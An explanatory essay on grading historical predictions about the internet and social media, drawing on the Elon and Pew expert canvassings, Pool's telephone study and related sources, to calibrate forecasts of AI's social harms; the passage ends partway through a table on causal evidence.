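# Scoring past predictions about the internet and social media to calibrate forecasts of AI harm

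## What it means to score old predictions, and why AI forecasters would want to

Scoring past predictions means using a fixed rule to decide whether each one came true, then counting how many did. Meteorologists routinely do this with rain forecasts. Few people have done it with predictions about how a new technology would affect society, although there are many about the internet. For *The Future of the Internet* (2005), Fox, Anderson and Rainie asked 1,286 internet experts in autumn 2004 to assess a list of predictions about the coming decade. Only 32% agreed that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that filters out opposing views on political and social issues. Another 37% disagreed, and the rest challenged the prediction or gave no answer.

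The statement's wording makes it hard to mark the majority wrong, even after years of hearing about echo chambers. Nobody defined how much filtering counts, or how to tell when "most people" are doing it. The statement also included a prediction that the filtering would polarize politics, so an expert could accept one half and reject the other. And 32% is the share of people who agreed, which is different from a 32% chance that the statement would come true.

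Scoring old predictions is useful now because experts, officials and critics are making similar predictions about AI's effects on democracy, mental health and fraud, and many of these can't be checked for years. Nobody has a long track record of predicting AI's social effects, but the people who predicted the internet's effects do have one. Forecasters can use it to judge how much to trust predictions of this kind.

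### The vocabulary of scoring

A **forecast** is a statement, made beforehand, that something will happen by some date. The most useful forecasts come with a probability. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani (2002) reserve the word for statements based on some kind of scientific modelling and call the rest predictions. Most claims about the internet in the 1990s were predictions in this sense. For instance, *Time* magazine's board of economists expected it to transform "nearly everything, mostly for good."

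A **resolution** is the decision, on a stated date and by a stated rule (the resolution criterion), about whether a forecast came true. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers fix the date and the rule before anyone makes a forecast. Harford (2014), in *How to see into the future*, describes a tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran with two colleagues. About 20,000 volunteers signed up to forecast events on a website and revise their forecasts when they saw fit. Once the time was up and the organisers had judged the forecasts, volunteers could compare their results with other people's.

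Old predictions about the internet are rarely easy to score. Book and Frontani found that most of the ones they collected had only a vague time frame, such as "in the years ahead." Few people gave a number. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, while Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, said 300 million by the end of the decade. Both guesses can be checked against a count of users, and Negroponte's was far too high.

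Whether a prediction is judged true can depend entirely on the date chosen for scoring it. Many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to become a broadcasting medium. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes how Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary in 1893 and eventually signed up more than six thousand subscribers for its news, stock prices and evening concerts. A judge in 1900 might have resolved the prediction as true, but radio later took over broadcasting. In a passage that Elon University reprints, the reporter Kate Field predicted in 1878 that two people talking hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other. This did not happen in her lifetime, but anyone with a phone can now do it. She gave no date, so nobody could ever have ruled her wrong.

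**Calibration** is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred questions, about seventy of the events should occur, so even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong quite often. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls how Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, explained this. Given three possible outcomes with chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pool would predict the last one because it is the likeliest, but he would also predict that he would be wrong, because the other two have a combined chance of 0.6.

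So one famous miss is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and a handful of misses is only slightly better. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on ten unrelated questions, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer of the events will happen. Judging a person or a school of thought therefore takes many predictions. These are usually summarized with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

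A **base rate** is how often predictions of a given kind have come true, and a **reference class** is the set of past cases used to calculate it. For example, people predicted that the telegraph would bring world peace, and later said the same of radio, the telephone, television and the internet. None of these predictions came true, so the base rate is zero out of five, which is a reason to doubt a sixth.

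Most cases are harder, because the answer depends on which class the forecaster picks. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technological forecasts for the rest of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* groups them into nine fields and reports that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. For a new claim about computers, the computer and communication forecasts give a starting point of 80%, and the whole list gives a much lower one. But the 80% measures how well two people foresaw technology, so it may be irrelevant to a claim about how society will behave, such as that chatbots will erode trust in elections.

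A forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts the estimate up or down for the particular facts of the case. People usually disagree about how far to adjust it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, re-examined Kahn and Wiener's forecasts because he wanted the track record of long-range forecasting to inform decisions about philanthropic investment. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a predicted AI harm is in much the same position.

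### Why the internet, and the two lessons people draw from it

The internet is the obvious comparison for AI partly because the worries overlap. It was the last technology to change how most people talk to each other, find things out and spend money, and people expect AI to change all of these again. Some of the same institutions have also collected forecasts about both. The Pew Research Center and Elon University, whose joint expert surveys began with the internet, asked in 2018 whether AI would leave most people better off in 2030, and about 63% of the experts who answered said yes, according to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*. People also habitually compare new technologies with earlier ones. Book and Frontani found 1990s writers comparing the internet with the printing press, and Al Gore expected its impact to rival that of machines replacing muscle power.

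Two stock lessons come out of the comparison, and they point in opposite directions.

One view is that the alarmists are always wrong, and that fears about AI are the latest in a long series of panics. People who argue this can cite old examples. As Book and Frontani recount, Plato's *Phaedrus* attacks writing as a threat to memory and wisdom, and early critics of the printing press thought it would make people ignorant because they would no longer need to memorise important facts.

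The other lesson people draw is that critics saw what the internet and social media would do, nobody with power listened, and the same thing is about to happen with AI.

Each of these is a checkable claim about a track record. "Always wrong" means that almost no predictions of harm came true. Two or three amusing examples from ancient Greece cannot establish that, because people retell the fears that now look silly and have less reason to retell the ones that proved sound. "We ignored the warnings" combines three claims: that people gave the warnings before the harm, that the harm arrived, and that those who could have acted did not. Scoring can settle the first two, but the third is a question for historians of policy.

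Both lessons could also be right, but about different harms. The alarmists may have had no grounds for worrying about one kind of harm and underestimated another, in which case a single verdict on them would be misleading about both.

Both lessons also leave out everyone who was not sounding an alarm. In 1876, William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, reportedly calling the device an electrical toy. American Heritage treats this as a candidate for the worst decision in American business history. Orton's mistake was expecting the telephone to matter very little.

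### Optimists, pessimists and sceptics

It helps to sort predictors into three camps. Optimists predicted a large benefit from the internet or social media, pessimists predicted a large harm, and sceptics predicted little effect either way. Optimists were the largest group in the early years. In *Imagining the Internet*, Anderson (2005) writes that most voices of the early 1990s favoured the new networks, and names Neil Postman, Paul Virilio, Sven Birkerts, Kirkpatrick Sale and Clifford Stoll as the leading opponents.

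Labels such as optimist, pessimist and sceptic fit predictions better than they fit people, so a scorer who classifies people by reputation will misclassify some of their predictions. The financier George Soros expected the internet's open access to information to challenge class divisions between countries, but also expected poor countries to fall further behind, which made him both an optimist and a pessimist. Anderson lists Stoll as an opponent, but Stoll's complaint that "the medium is being oversold" is sceptical. One anonymous expert in the 2004 survey made a sceptical forecast for a gloomy reason, predicting that the internet would not change most institutions very much because spam, porn and phishing were discouraging people from using it productively.

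Predictions from all three camps need to be scored by the same rules. Vague optimism is especially easy to score as correct because almost any state of the world fits "mostly for good," while a pessimist who named a date and a number can be clearly wrong.

The predictions worth scoring for AI's sake fall mainly in three domains, and they are unevenly spread across them.

- **Democracy** drew a great many. In the 2004 survey Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrote that governments would "tend toward democracy" because of the internet, and other experts worried about extremist groups.
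- **Mental health** became a direct subject of the Pew and Elon surveys later. In the 2018 edition nearly a third of the experts expected digital life to be mostly harmful to people's health, mental fitness and happiness over the following decade.
- **Fraud** left the thinnest early record. Among the 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995 that Book and Frontani gathered, exactly one mentioned spam, and its author thought software on users' own machines would eventually control it.

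The thin record on fraud points to a limit of the whole method. If nobody predicted a harm, there is nothing to score, so a base rate built only from past predictions will leave out the harms that came as a surprise.

### Pool and the telephone

Pool had already tried something close to this with an older technology, the telephone. For his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, he and his students collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years from official documents, technical publications, speeches by government and business leaders, and marketing literature. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had coded 19,553 newspaper editorials from five countries by hand, checking each for 416 symbols, but stopped because the work was too laborious.

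They sorted these by form. Book and Frontani, who borrowed the scheme for the internet, set out its four types:

- **Type A:** people will use the technology in manner x.
- **Type B:** people will use it in manner x, and society will change in manner y.
- **Type C:** with wide use of the technology, society will change in manner x.
- **Type D:** anything else.

Scorers need different evidence for different types of prediction. A prediction that people will buy airline tickets online is type A and can be scored from sales figures. A prediction that the internet will make the world more democratic is type C. Scoring it requires a measure of democracy and an argument that the internet, rather than something else that happened in the same years, changed that measure.

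Pool then asked which forecasts had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. The best came from people who considered both what the device could do and who would pay for it. Few people did both, and most of what Pool read contained little market analysis. Predictions that the telephone would defeat crime fared badly, and they had come from journalists and reformers, not from telephone engineers or the police. Other people had predicted that it would help criminals. Pool could not say with much confidence what made someone a good forecaster. Book and Frontani cite later research in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate the success of a technology.

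Among the hopes and fears that Pool recorded were predictions that the telephone would further democracy, let workers leave the cities, reduce loneliness and foster world peace. Elon University, in an excerpt from Anderson's book, says the list matches later predictions about the internet almost exactly. That is a reader's impression from comparing two lists. It shows that people greet new media in similar ways, but not that the outcomes were similar, which we would need to know to calculate a base rate.

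Pool also said that "aft-casts," which look back instead of ahead, are "almost as hard as forecasts," according to American Heritage. We can know what happened without knowing what caused it. For example, cities did spread out during the telephone's first century, but cars also arrived in that period.

His book led directly to the largest collection of internet predictions, because Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet research, suggested that Elon University repeat the telephone study for the internet. The suggestion came in 2000 according to Elon, or in mid-2001 according to the 2005 Pew report. Book and Frontani, whose study came first, decided not to grade their 244 predictions because the wording of most made measurement impossible. Anderson's team then built a database of more than 4,000 statements from 1990 to 1995. They also left out verdicts because, according to Elon, it was too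 soon to tell whether most of the statements were valid. The expert surveys began in 2004, and their organisers later checked some of the forecasts. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed what earlier experts had expected of 2020 and judged many of the forecasts accurate, while others had missed much of what shaped the technology.

Grading this record takes six steps, in an order that protects against hindsight. The scorer first collects predictions by a rule that ignores how they turned out, then rewrites each one as a question with a date and a resolution criterion before looking up the answer. The third step is to judge the outcomes against the evidence, and the fourth is to score optimists, pessimists and sceptics with the same formula. The scorer then sorts the results into reference classes and calculates their base rates. Finally, the scorer applies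 those rates to a present forecast about AI, adjusting them wherever AI differs from the internet in a way that affects that forecast.

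## Collecting old predictions without picking only the memorable ones

A scorer has to choose the source of the predictions before looking up how any of them turned out, because otherwise the outcomes influence the choice. Suppose people made 1,000 predictions about the internet and half of them came true. If journalists later retell 5% of the failures, because they are funnier, and 1% of the successes, readers will see 25 failures and 5 successes. The hit rate among those 30 is 17% instead of 50%, and collecting more retold predictions doesn't correct it. This is **selection bias**, which occurs when a case's chance of entering the sample depends on what the sample is meant to measure.

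Predictions about the internet survive mainly in popular quotations, in Elon University's database for 1990–1995, and in the expert canvassings that Pew and Elon began in 2004. Each source is biased in a different way.

### Famous quotations

*25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet* (Tait, 2016) marked the web's 25th anniversary as a public service by listing five quotations from the 1990s. In one clear failure, Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote in 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. At a conference in 1997, he blended a copy of the column with water and ate it.

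The other four don't belong in a count of failures. Brian Carpenter complained that web pages have no expiry date, so information might stay online until it was five years out of date. Tait replies with a joke about a promotional website for a 1998 film, which means Carpenter was right. Tim Berners-Lee hoped his daughter would find a colour screen in a cereal packet, but gave no date. Waring Partridge made the general remark that most successful things don't require retraining 250 million people. John Allen thought that anonymous groups would restrain their own members. Tait answers him with a survey of online harassment, which is relevant but doesn't show how most groups behaved.

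Selective quotation can also make the same person look prescient or foolish. Tait opens with Clifford Stoll's 1995 *Newsweek* column, in which Stoll scoffed at Nicholas Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Negroponte was right about that, but his guess of a billion users by 2000 was far too high. Writers will quote the first prediction to praise visionaries and the second to mock hype.

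Critics benefit from the same habit, because journalists go back to the critic whose warning came true, not the one who warned about something that never happened. Quotations like these can illustrate a kind of mistake, but not how common it was.

### The Elon database, 1990–1995

The Elon database is much better because its compilers tried to gather every prediction they could find. Work began in 2003, when Harlan Makemson, a professor of media history at Elon University, had 65 students each spend several hours finding and logging predictions. Janna Anderson then spent six months checking and cleaning the data. They carried over none of the 244 predictions that Book and Frontani had collected.

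The team first spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s. According to Elon University, they then spent eight months searching for those names in books, newspaper and magazine databases, and search engines. They also kept predictions by anyone else they came across ("We took anything we saw," they write), so the list grew to about 1,000 names. They collected more than 4,200 statements from nearly 500 publications.

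According to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database*, each entry has the predictor's name and type of expertise, the dates of the prediction and its publication, the medium, and one of eight topics. Seven topics have subtopics, such as "Democracy," "Social Withdrawal/Addiction" and "Crime/Fraud/Terrorism." The search page, the university's *Early 1990s Database*, lets users filter entries by subtopic, year and expertise, so a scorer can list a whole subtopic and draw from it at random.

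The database has several weaknesses for this purpose:

- Coders filed each prediction under a single topic even when several fitted, so a search of one subtopic will miss some relevant entries.
- There is no field for the date by which a prediction should come true, or for whether the predictor was an optimist, a pessimist or a sceptic. The scorer has to add both.
- Many quotations reached the database through reporters and editors, who may have trimmed or misquoted them.
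- The coders left out statements without a clear date.
- Bill Gates and Negroponte wrote whole books of predictions, so they have more entries than they should.

The list of 200 names may have a subtler bias. The team drew it up in 2003, after the internet had clearly succeeded, and by then people whose predictions had held up may have been easier to find. Nobody has measured this effect.

A scorer should also avoid the ready-made selections on the home page of Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, such as "Brief, Biting Predictions," because somebody chose them for their style. The collection stops in 1995, so it contains nothing about modern social media.

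### The Pew and Elon canvassings, 2004–2020

The canvassings continue the record from 2004. They are especially useful because the organisers asked every respondent about identically worded predictions, usually with a target year, and published how many disagreed. The record therefore includes predictions that failed as well as those that came true.

The table combines Elon University's *Future of Digital Life Canvassings* with the method statements for individual rounds, such as Pew Research Center's *Experts Say the ‘New Normal’ in 2025 Will Be Far More Tech-Driven* (2021).

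| Canvassing | Respondents | Main target date |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,286 | 2014 |
| 2005–06 | 742 | 2020 |
| 2007–08 | 1,196 | 2020 |
| 2009–10 | 895 | 2020 |
| 2011 | not in Elon's list | 2020 |
| 2014 | more than 1,600 | 2025 |
| 2016 | more than 1,500 | the next decade |
| 2017 | 1,116 | the next 10 years |
| 2017–18 | 1,150 | the next decade |
| 2018 | 979 | 2030 |
| 2019 | 979 | 2030 |
| 2020 | 915 | 2025 |

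These are opt-in samples, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for them. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005), the organisers of the 2004 round e-mailed just under 1,000 people, starting with the 200 names from the Elon database, and asked them to pass the invitation on. The survey page got 1,892 visits and 1,286 people finished, which Pew reports as a completion rate of 68%. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people received a forwarded invitation. In 2019 the organisers invited more than 10,000 people and 979 answered, according to Pew's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy*.

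Technology insiders dominate the Pew canvassings. About half of the 2004 respondents had been online before 1993. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006) lists members of the Internet Society, the World Wide Web Consortium and similar bodies among those invited to the 2005–06 canvassing. The organisers also went back to earlier respondents, so the twelve canvassings are not independent samples. Of the 640 respondents who gave details about themselves in 2019, 75% were based in North America.

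For the 2009–10 round, Anderson and Rainie (2010) compared 371 long-standing experts with the whole sample of 895 and found little difference. The similarity is less reassuring than it looks, because the other 524 were recruited by the experts or through links with Pew's internet project. A sample of teachers, police officers or fraud investigators might have answered quite differently.

The organisers also chose what to ask. According to Pew Research Center, in 2004 they tried to write about equal numbers of statements with good, bad and neutral outcomes. The number of gloomy statements therefore reflects how they balanced the questionnaire, and only the answers show how pessimistic the respondents were. Some of the statements grew out of predictions in the 1990s database, and according to Elon University, the team deliberately gave them several layers to provoke discussion.

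Sceptics can be counted properly only on questions with a separate answer for little or no change, so they are hard to find in the early rounds. In 2005–06 respondents could agree, disagree or skip, so disagreeing with a hopeful scenario could mean expecting little change or expecting harm. In 2009–10 they had to choose between two scenarios, and not every pair gave sceptics a clear choice. The pair on institutions did, because one option was that governments and businesses would mostly keep their 20th-century ways of dealing with the public. The pair on intelligence combined no improvement and possibly lower IQs in one option, which both sceptics and pessimists would have picked. The 2017–18 question on well-being and the 2019 question on democracy both offered a separate answer for little or no change.

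Respondents also did not always choose the scenario they thought more likely. Anderson and Rainie report that many people who chose the scenario in which information would flow freely online in 2020 added that this was a hope. The organisers told participants that they would struggle with most of the choices, and that their written explanations mattered more than the choices.

Those written answers are a second set of predictions, made by individuals. The published reports contain the answers the organisers liked best, but for some rounds, including 2019, the organisers also posted the complete set, which a scorer should use instead.

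### Why the 2020 look-back is not a hit rate

In December 2020 Vogels and colleagues reviewed four canvassings that had asked about life in 2020 and concluded that many of the forecasts were accurate. Two of the three reviewers, Lee Rainie and Anderson, run the canvassings. The review is the closest thing to an official grading of the canvassings' record, so people may well quote it as one.

The four rounds contained 33 scenarios or pairs of scenarios (7, 8, 10 and 8). The authors reviewed eight trends and gave no rule for choosing them. One trend, virtual and augmented reality, combines two scenarios, so the review covers nine of the 33. For each trend, they described what had happened since and interviewed one or two past respondents, nine people in all, but gave no scores.

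The full text of Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) calls the blurring of work and home "indisputably true," helped by a pandemic that sent many people home to work. It says that the two scenarios about virtual and augmented reality had not come true, nor had either of the paired scenarios about technology firms and governments. It calls the experts who doubted that English would displace other languages online "somewhat accurate, but with large caveats." The evidence on social tolerance favoured the majority, who had doubted that the internet would increase it. Results for the other three, on intelligence, cheap mobile access and more responsive institutions, were mixed.

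If the larger share of experts is taken as the forecast, the nine scenarios include one clear hit, two probable hits, three mixed results and three misses. A strict judge who counts only the clear hit would score this as one out of nine, or 11%. A lenient judge who counts everything except the plain misses would score it as six out of nine, or 67%. The review has no information about the other 24 scenarios, so the rate for all 33 could be anywhere from 3% (strict, if the rest were all misses) to 91% (lenient, if they were all hits).

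The interviews don't narrow this down. On virtual and augmented reality, the paper interviews Susan Mernit, who had doubted that the technology would become mainstream by 2020, but nobody who had endorsed the scenarios. It credits Stowe Boyd with accurately predicting how firms and governments would become entangled, although the more popular scenario on that subject failed. A panel of experts can always claim a success if the majority's view is scored on one question and a single perceptive respondent's view on the next.

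The paper also contains small errors that matter to anyone reusing the data. The summary dates the English question to 2011 and the institutions question to 2005–06, but the detailed section dates them to 2005–06 and 2009–10, respectively. On the intelligence question, the paper reports that 81% of experts agreed, but the figure for everyone who answered was 76%. A scorer should take the wording and numbers from the original reports.

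The interviews are more useful for finding out what experts think they overlooked. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, said that he had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion.

### A procedure that someone else can repeat

1. **Write down the sampling frame**, the full list from which the predictions will come. For 1990–1995 this could be every entry in the three Elon subtopics on democracy, addiction and fraud. For the canvassings it should be every statement in every round that has come due, and with so few there is no need to sample.

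2. **Set the inclusion rules.** A reasonable set requires a public statement about the future, made by a named or traceable source before a cut-off date, that describes some effect on the domain in question. Vague predictions stay in with the code "cannot be scored." Dropping them quietly would hide how often each camp was vague.

3. **Draw at random.** Number the items, shuffle them by computer with a published random seed, and work down the list without skipping. Use a separate shuffle for each domain, or fraud will supply too few cases. Cap the number of predictions from any one person at, say, three, so that Gates and Negroponte don't swamp everyone else.

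4. **Code each item before looking up the outcome.** Record the camp, the domain, the date of the prediction and the date it falls due, with "none stated" where there is no due date. Judge the camp from the words of the prediction and hide the name, since people tend to read Stoll as a pessimist whatever the sentence says.

5. **Have two people code independently**, and report how often they agree before they discuss their differences.

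6. **Log every exclusion** with its reason and who decided.

The number of predictions to draw depends on how precise the answer has to be. With 100 scorable predictions, a hit rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 25, the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to separate optimists from pessimists unless their hit rates are very far apart. Many early predictions are too vague to score, so the scorer will have to draw considerably more than 100 to end up with 100 that are scorable.

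Book and Frontani report agreement of 89–100% between their two coders at each stage of coding. A raw percentage overstates the coders' reliability when most items fall into one category, as they did in the early 1990s, because the coders would often agree by chance. Suppose both coders label 80% of the items optimistic. They would agree 68% of the time by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, which means their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect. Coders should report kappa alongside the percentage.

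Some years, notably 1996 to 2003, have no existing list of predictions to sample from, and neither do the critics of social media who never answered a canvassing. Newspaper archives are the obvious place to look for both. Book and Frontani searched the Lexis-Nexis archive for the internet together with "predict" or "forecast," but Elon's team found that the most common sign of a prediction was the word "will." A search for "predict" misses most predictions worded that way, and a search for "will" returns almost everything. It is slower but safer to choose the publications and years, draw articles about the internet at random, and read each one in full.

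### Checking someone else's collection

Anyone judging a finished collection should first ask how many predictions the collector considered. Without that number, the hit rate has no denominator. When the source is public, readers can count for themselves, as they can with the nine scenarios out of 33. Three of those nine come from the seven scenarios of 2005–06 and only one from the eight of 2011, and a collector should explain that kind of unevenness.

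The mix of outcomes is another clue to whether a collection favors memorable predictions. A representative collection contains many dull cases, such as predictions that partly came true or that nobody can score. If every prediction was a triumph or a disaster, someone probably picked the dramatic ones. Vogels and colleagues do reasonably well here because they reported misses and mixed results, but they may still have preferred trends on which something interesting had happened by 2020.

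The best way to check a collection for selective picking is to compare it with a random sample from the same source. Suppose a critic presents ten predictions from the Elon database, nine of which failed, but only 40% of a random sample failed. At that rate, the chance of nine or more failures in ten random draws would be about 1 in 600. The collection is not a fair sample, even if the critic quoted all ten predictions correctly.

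## Turning a vague prediction into a question with an answer

Most predictions drawn at random from the Elon database or the canvassings can't be scored as right or wrong until somebody decides what the words mean. Forecasting websites settle the meaning before a question opens. Under a test that Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to Philip Tetlock, a question is too vague if a genuine clairvoyant could not tell you whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so Metaculus suggests replacing it with narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

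Someone scoring an old prediction can look up what happened, but vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether the prediction came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares two examples. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991 is harder to check, because it could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

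### Filling in what the prediction leaves out

A question that can be resolved states who it is about, what to measure, how large a change counts, by when, in which country, and compared with what. Few old predictions cover all six. In 2004 Fox and colleagues asked experts whether civic involvement would "increase substantially" over ten years thanks to growing use of the internet, and 42% agreed. The statement mentioned membership of groups of all kinds, perhaps even bowling leagues. A scorer could fill in the gaps like this:

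- **Who:** American adults. The statement names nobody, but most of the survey's other statements are about American life.
- **Measure:** the percentage who belong to at least one organised group, from a survey that asked the same question at both dates. Peter Levine of the University of Maryland warned in his reply that counting mailing lists as associations could be a mistake, so this version leaves them out.
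- **Size:** "substantially" needs a number. It should be larger than the ordinary movement of the survey from one decade to the next. Five percentage points will do for illustration.
- **Date:** 2014, or the nearest year in which the survey ran.
- **Place:** the United States.
- **Comparison:** the 2004 level.

The question is now whether group membership among American adults was at least five points higher in 2014 than in 2004. Another scorer might reasonably choose three points, or include mailing lists, so it helps to write a strict and a lenient version before looking anything up. If both lead to the same verdict, the vagueness did not affect the result. If they differ, the scorer should report both.

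The question also needs to name its source. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with "Will Congress do a good job?", improves it to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026, and then specifies the first update of a particular newspaper's tracker after that date. Old forecasts need a back-up source too, because the data may have gaps. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

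Loose wording can cause trouble even when people have money at stake. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. Wording can also be too narrow. *Systematizing epistemics* gives the example of asking whether Democrats will pass one particular numbered bill. If Congress passes the same measures in a different bill, the answer is no, even though what people wanted to know about has happened.

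### Splitting a compound statement

The 2004 statement about politics contains five claims in two sentences. It predicted that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that filtered out opposing views, and that this would further polarize political discourse and make "meaningful consensus" on public problems difficult or impossible.

Three of the five are **outcome claims**, predictions that something will happen. The other two are **causal claims**, predictions that the internet, or something people do with it, will cause something to happen. Phrases such as "this will," "thanks to" and "because of" usually introduce a causal claim.

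| Claim | Kind | A question that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people filter | Outcome | In 2014, did more than half of American internet users get most of their online political news from sources they agreed with? |
| Discourse is more polarized | Outcome | Was the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party wider than in 2004? |
| Consensus is difficult or impossible | Outcome | Did Congress pass fewer major laws with majority support in both parties in 2013–14 than in 2003–04? |
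| Filtering polarizes | Causal | Would the gap have been narrower if people had filtered less? |
| Filtering blocks consensus | Causal | Would Congress have passed more such laws if people had filtered less? |

None of these substitutes is perfect. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate the parties from 0 to 100, but its main survey runs in presidential election years, so a scorer would have to use 2012 or 2016. The ratings also measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters, while "political discourse" could also mean the tone of debate. Consensus is even harder to score, because agreement on public problems is nearly always difficult and a single bipartisan law shows that it is not impossible. One respondent asked whether the country had a meaningful consensus at any point in the 19th century.

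A forecaster can be right about an outcome without thinking the internet is its main cause. Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University expected American society to keep polarizing, but he attributed this to a clash of values and thought the internet would only contribute to it. Scoring his whole statement as right or wrong would lose that distinction.

Splitting also shows what to do when an early link in the chain fails. If most people were not filtering in 2014, "this will further polarize" refers to something that never happened. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI by type, treat claims of the form "if X happens, it will cause Y" as a separate kind. When X does not happen, the causal claim is void, and the scorer should not count it as true or false. Polarization may still have risen for other reasons, in which case that outcome claim is true. (The verdicts on all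 of these are in the section on democracy.)

A chain of outcomes is usually less likely than any single outcome in it. An expert who gave each of the three outcomes a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, should have given the whole chain a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and disagreed with the statement. One respondent wrote that the questions usually took this form, and asked how to answer if he expected A and B but not C.

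Splitting a prediction into parts can inflate the count. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, while Kurzweil counted 108 or 147 in his own reviews. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of the volunteer raters marked the first false and the second true. The second was almost bound to be true, so Kurzweil got a hit for predicting very little. The simplest remedy is to judge the parts separately but give them weights that add up to one, so that a long sentence does not count for more than a short one.

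### What counts as evidence of a cause

The causal claims are much harder to settle because nobody can compare our world with one in which people never took up the internet.

The weakest evidence is a trend in which something got worse after people adopted the technology. A trend can settle a claim about an outcome but provides little evidence about the cause, since many other things changed in the same years. The trend itself can also depend on the comparison. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, report that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. *Happiness and social media* (2026) reports that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults', although social media is equally common there. A scorer could call the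 decline nearly universal or regional, depending on which comparison the criterion named.

A correlation between people is slightly better evidence. If teenagers who use social media heavily are more depressed than those who use it lightly, social media may be the cause, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. In a natural experiment, something outside people's control determines who gets the technology first. A cable company might reach one town years before its neighbour because of the terrain. In a randomized trial, people don't choose whether they are in the group that uses the technology. Researchers assign them by chance, so the groups are alike on average.

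That is the usual ranking, and it works for claims about individual users. It can mislead when the prediction is about a whole society. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to stop using social media for two weeks, a design known as a reduction experiment, and find that the quitters feel slightly better. A sceptic might cite this as proof that social media cannot explain a national rise in depression, and a pessimist as proof that it does. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why the sceptic is wrong:

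- The participants quit after years of use, but the claim is about starting. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may go on doing it for three weeks without the apps.
- Most of the trials last one to three weeks, and teenagers use social media for years. A longer break might help more, or the benefit might wear off.
- One person quits while her friends carry on. They can still show her posts or pass on their low mood, and she may feel left out.

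Felton thinks scale is perhaps the most important of these for a prediction about society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar point about news feeds. If researchers switch one person to a chronological feed, that person's friends still share posts that the algorithm chose for them, so the trial tends to underestimate the algorithm's effect. Haidt and Rausch describe a study, led by Leonardo Bursztyn, that asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for a month. The average was $59, but it fell below zero if most other students on campus gave it up too, meaning that they would pay to be rid of it. These amounts don't measure mental health, but the students clearly saw quitting together differently from quitting alone.

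A small average effect can also mean many more severe cases. Suppose 10% of teenagers have symptoms severe enough for a diagnosis, and social media raises everyone's symptom score by a tenth of a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a very small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.9%, or nearly a fifth more cases.

The pessimist's interpretation is no more certain. Participants know whether they have quit, and people who expect to feel better may report that they do. Felton acknowledges that economic conditions may also have harmed teenagers' mental health over the same years. The two-week result is consistent with a large effect on society, a small one, or none.

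Trials that randomize whole schools or towns come closer to the right comparison, though they cannot recreate a decade of change in a national culture. Felton expects to learn most by combining imperfect kinds of evidence. The table applies this idea by limiting how far each kind of evidence can move a causal verdict towards 0 (false) or 1 (true). The limits are conventions, and another scorer could use different ones, as long as they set them before reading the studies.

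| Best evidence available | Claim about individual users | Claim about a whole society |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | No verdict | No verdict |
| Correlation between people | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
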